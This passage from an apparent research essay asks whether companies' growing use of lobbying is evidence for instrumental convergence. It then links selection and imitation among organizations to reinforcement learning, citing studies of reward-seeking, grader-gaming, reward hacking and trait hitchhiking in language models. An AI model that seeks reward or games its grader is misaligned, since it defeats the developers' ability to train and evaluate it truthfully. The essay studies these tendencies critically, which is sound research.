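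Survival alone couldn't produce such growth, even if companies that lobbied never died. Listed companies died at about 5.8 percent a year in the study by Daepp and colleagues. If only the companies that didn't lobby died, at that same rate, the share that lobbied would take 38 years to rise from 10 percent to half. At the 3.8 percent rate that Lewis's data imply for federal agencies, it would take 58 years. Selection by survival is weakest among organizations that rarely close, which include many of the agencies needed to test convergence.

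Selection by survival, in its pure form, changes the mix of companies without changing any individual company. But Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook each went from having no lobbyists to having many, so selection can't be the main reason that American companies took up lobbying.

### Three objections to selection arguments

Edith Penrose criticized Alchian's argument in 1952, partly because firms have nothing like genes and their managers make plans. A company that sees a rival win a contract can hire the rival's lobbyist, whereas an animal can't decide to grow thicker fur. Competition in nature is fierce because animals reproduce, but in business it is fierce because people want profits. Alchian's argument therefore relies on a motive to get the competition started, even though it is supposed to work whatever firms' motives are. Alchian could accept much of this, since he never denied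 that managers have purposes, and he brought those purposes into his argument later in the article.

Sidney Winter examined in 1964 what selection requires. Firms have to keep doing whatever made them successful, profitable firms have to expand, and conditions have to stay much the same for long enough. Lobbying fits the first requirement well, because companies that lobby one year nearly always lobby the next. It is less clear that profitable firms expand, since large American companies have been paying out more cash than they put into buildings and equipment.

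The philosopher Jon Elster objected more generally to explaining a practice by its benefits. If nobody intended the benefit, he argued, an explanation must identify a feedback mechanism, a causal path by which the benefit keeps the practice going. Showing that lobbying is good for a company is therefore not enough. A complete explanation might be that lobbying wins the company contracts that keep it solvent, and it goes on lobbying out of habit while similar companies without lobbyists close. A researcher could check each step. Elster's objection resembles Thorstad's complaint that writers on AI move too quickly from the usefulness of power to the claim that agents will pursue it.

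Selection can spread a habit that has no benefit. Suppose an industry has 20 large companies, half of which lobby, and 80 small ones, none of which do. Lobbying has no effect on survival, but 98 percent of large companies survive each year and only 94 percent of small ones. After a year, on average, 9.8 of the 10 companies that lobby remain, along with 85 of the other 90. The ratio of companies that lobby to those that don't has risen by 3.8 percent, nearly twice the rate in the 111-year example, only because all the companies that lobby are large. Even if selection spread lobbying, this wouldn't establish the payoff premise.

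### Imitation and pressure to conform

Firms can also copy each other, which spreads a practice much faster than the failure of competitors does. Alchian gave imitation the role that heredity has in biology. He thought managers copy successful firms because they can't work out the best action for themselves, and because failure is easier to excuse when they have followed standard practice. For example, a board will find it harder to defend itself after losing an important vote in Congress if it never hired a lobbyist.

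*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 article, describes three kinds of pressure that make organizations alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and from others an organization depends on, as when a funder demands a certain kind of accounts. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main reason organizations were becoming more alike.

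DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where organizations have vague goals or poorly understood methods. Lobbying fits the second condition because its effects are hard to measure. Normative pressure seems likely too, since trade associations, unions and citizen groups all employ lobbyists who learned the work in government.

What firms copy can still be some evidence of what works. If firms imitate rivals that prospered because they lobbied, lobbying spreads partly because it is useful, though the imitators may not understand this. But a successful company has hundreds of habits, and outsiders can't easily tell which of them made it successful, so companies that imitate large rivals will copy their lobbying whether or not it helped them.

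Imitation doesn't explain the timing of lobbying very well. Companies spent more on the Waxman–Markey bill when they had more at stake, and executives gave more to politicians who had just joined a relevant committee. Copying others wouldn't produce such a close match between effort and usefulness. Imitation probably matters more when an organization decides whether to hire its first lobbyist, because it has no experience of its own to guide it.

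### Lobbyists who teach firms to want lobbying

In the early 1970s, the heads of companies such as General Electric and General Motors joined forces against stricter labour and environmental standards, which would have raised their costs. According to New America's *America Is Not a Democracy*, they mostly wanted to stop bills that could hurt them. Professional lobbyists then persuaded chief executives that lobbying could also get their companies benefits from government.

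In an earlier paper with the same title as his book, Drutman (2012) calls this a path-dependent learning process. Companies open Washington offices for many reasons, but doing so leads them to value lobbying more and to look for opportunities as well as threats. The lobbyists follow politics all day, and managers at headquarters depend on them to find out what matters.

Brookings' *America's Lobbying Addiction*, a review of Drutman's book, describes lobbying as an arms race that has mainly benefited lobbyists. There is so much lobbying that clients can't tell which efforts work, and lobbyists can exploit that uncertainty. Clients who insist on measurable results end up asking for narrow favours for themselves, which creates more work for lobbyists.

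But the lobbyists may also have been right. If managers had underestimated what government could do for them, hiring someone who knew better would lead to more lobbying and benefit the owners, so the increase would be a deliberate strategy adopted late. The evidence on whether lobbying raises a company's market value is too mixed to show whether the lobbyists were right. Drutman also relied partly on interviews with corporate lobbyists, who may exaggerate how much they taught their employers. His account does fit Google's spending, which stayed high after its first antitrust investigation ended. A simple response to threats would not explain that.

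Threats and opportunities therefore seem to explain much of when companies start lobbying and what they lobby about. Lobbyists' own interests probably explain part of why companies continue. Nearly all of this evidence comes from investor-owned firms. For organizations with other final goals, the best evidence of strategy comes from the universities and cities that lobbied when they were most likely to benefit.

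### What each answer does to the argument

Instrumental convergence in the strict sense concerns agents that understand how a subgoal helps them. Such an agent should drop the subgoal when it stops helping and adopt it in unfamiliar situations where it would help. A company that opened a Brussels lobbying office as soon as the European Union gained power over its business would fit this pattern. If organizations mostly behave like this, the original argument needs no change.

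Selection could produce the same pattern without foresight. It favours whatever keeps an organization going, even if that does nothing for the organization's final goal. A charity that is excellent at raising money but poor at curing disease can outlast one with the opposite strengths. Selection could therefore make the pursuit premise look true even if the payoff premise is false. But AI training is also a kind of selection, so a pattern that arose this way among organizations might also arise in machines.

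Simple imitation is the explanation that would most weaken the argument, because organizations that copy one another aren't independent evidence. Language models learn from human writing, so they might also copy people's pursuit of power, but that would be evidence of how people behave rather than of what agents with a wide range of goals tend to do. If organizations seek growth and influence because insiders benefit, that motive would have no counterpart in an AI system.

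### Selection in AI training

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the replicator equation describes both this process and evolution. Biologists interpret the equation as types reproducing at different rates, while AI researchers interpret it as the result of many very small updates to a model. Elster's feedback mechanism is easy to identify in reinforcement learning because the training program uses the reward to change the model.

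*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart in AI training to convergence among organizations. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, including chess. Only about 100 of those updates can reinforce a trick that works only in chess, but all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. The habit spreads because it serves many ends, even if nothing in the process recognizes this.

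In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it becomes dominant. The same could be true of power-seeking if it helped with enough of the training tasks. But the result assumes that reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do, and the model simplifies in other ways, such as by classing every attempt as either reward-seeking or not.

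Useless traits can spread in training too, like lobbying in the industry with 20 large companies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows a trait, $T$ is the trait's average level, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update changes the answer's probability. If answers with the trait tend to gain probability, the trait becomes more common even though the reward ignores it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

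Selection can work much faster in training than among companies. If every update multiplied a behaviour's odds by 1.02, the behaviour would go from 10 percent to half in 111 updates, and each of these arithmetic runs had 100 updates. Rare behaviours may take longer, because in the formula that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses for a language model, each batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how often it already occurs. The report found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later course better than starting frequency alone.

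Selection may also produce foresight. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates models that do things that earn unintended reward from models that reason about what will earn reward. A simulated boat learned to spin in circles for points with no concept of a reward, much as Alchian's drivers found fuel without looking for it. A model that reasons about reward is closer to the agents in Bostrom's thesis, since it can apply the same reasoning to a new task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

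Whether current training produces such models is less clear. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original finding, though it suggests the effect depends on the model or its training. Both experiments tested whom a model tries to please, so neither shows that training makes models seek power or resources.
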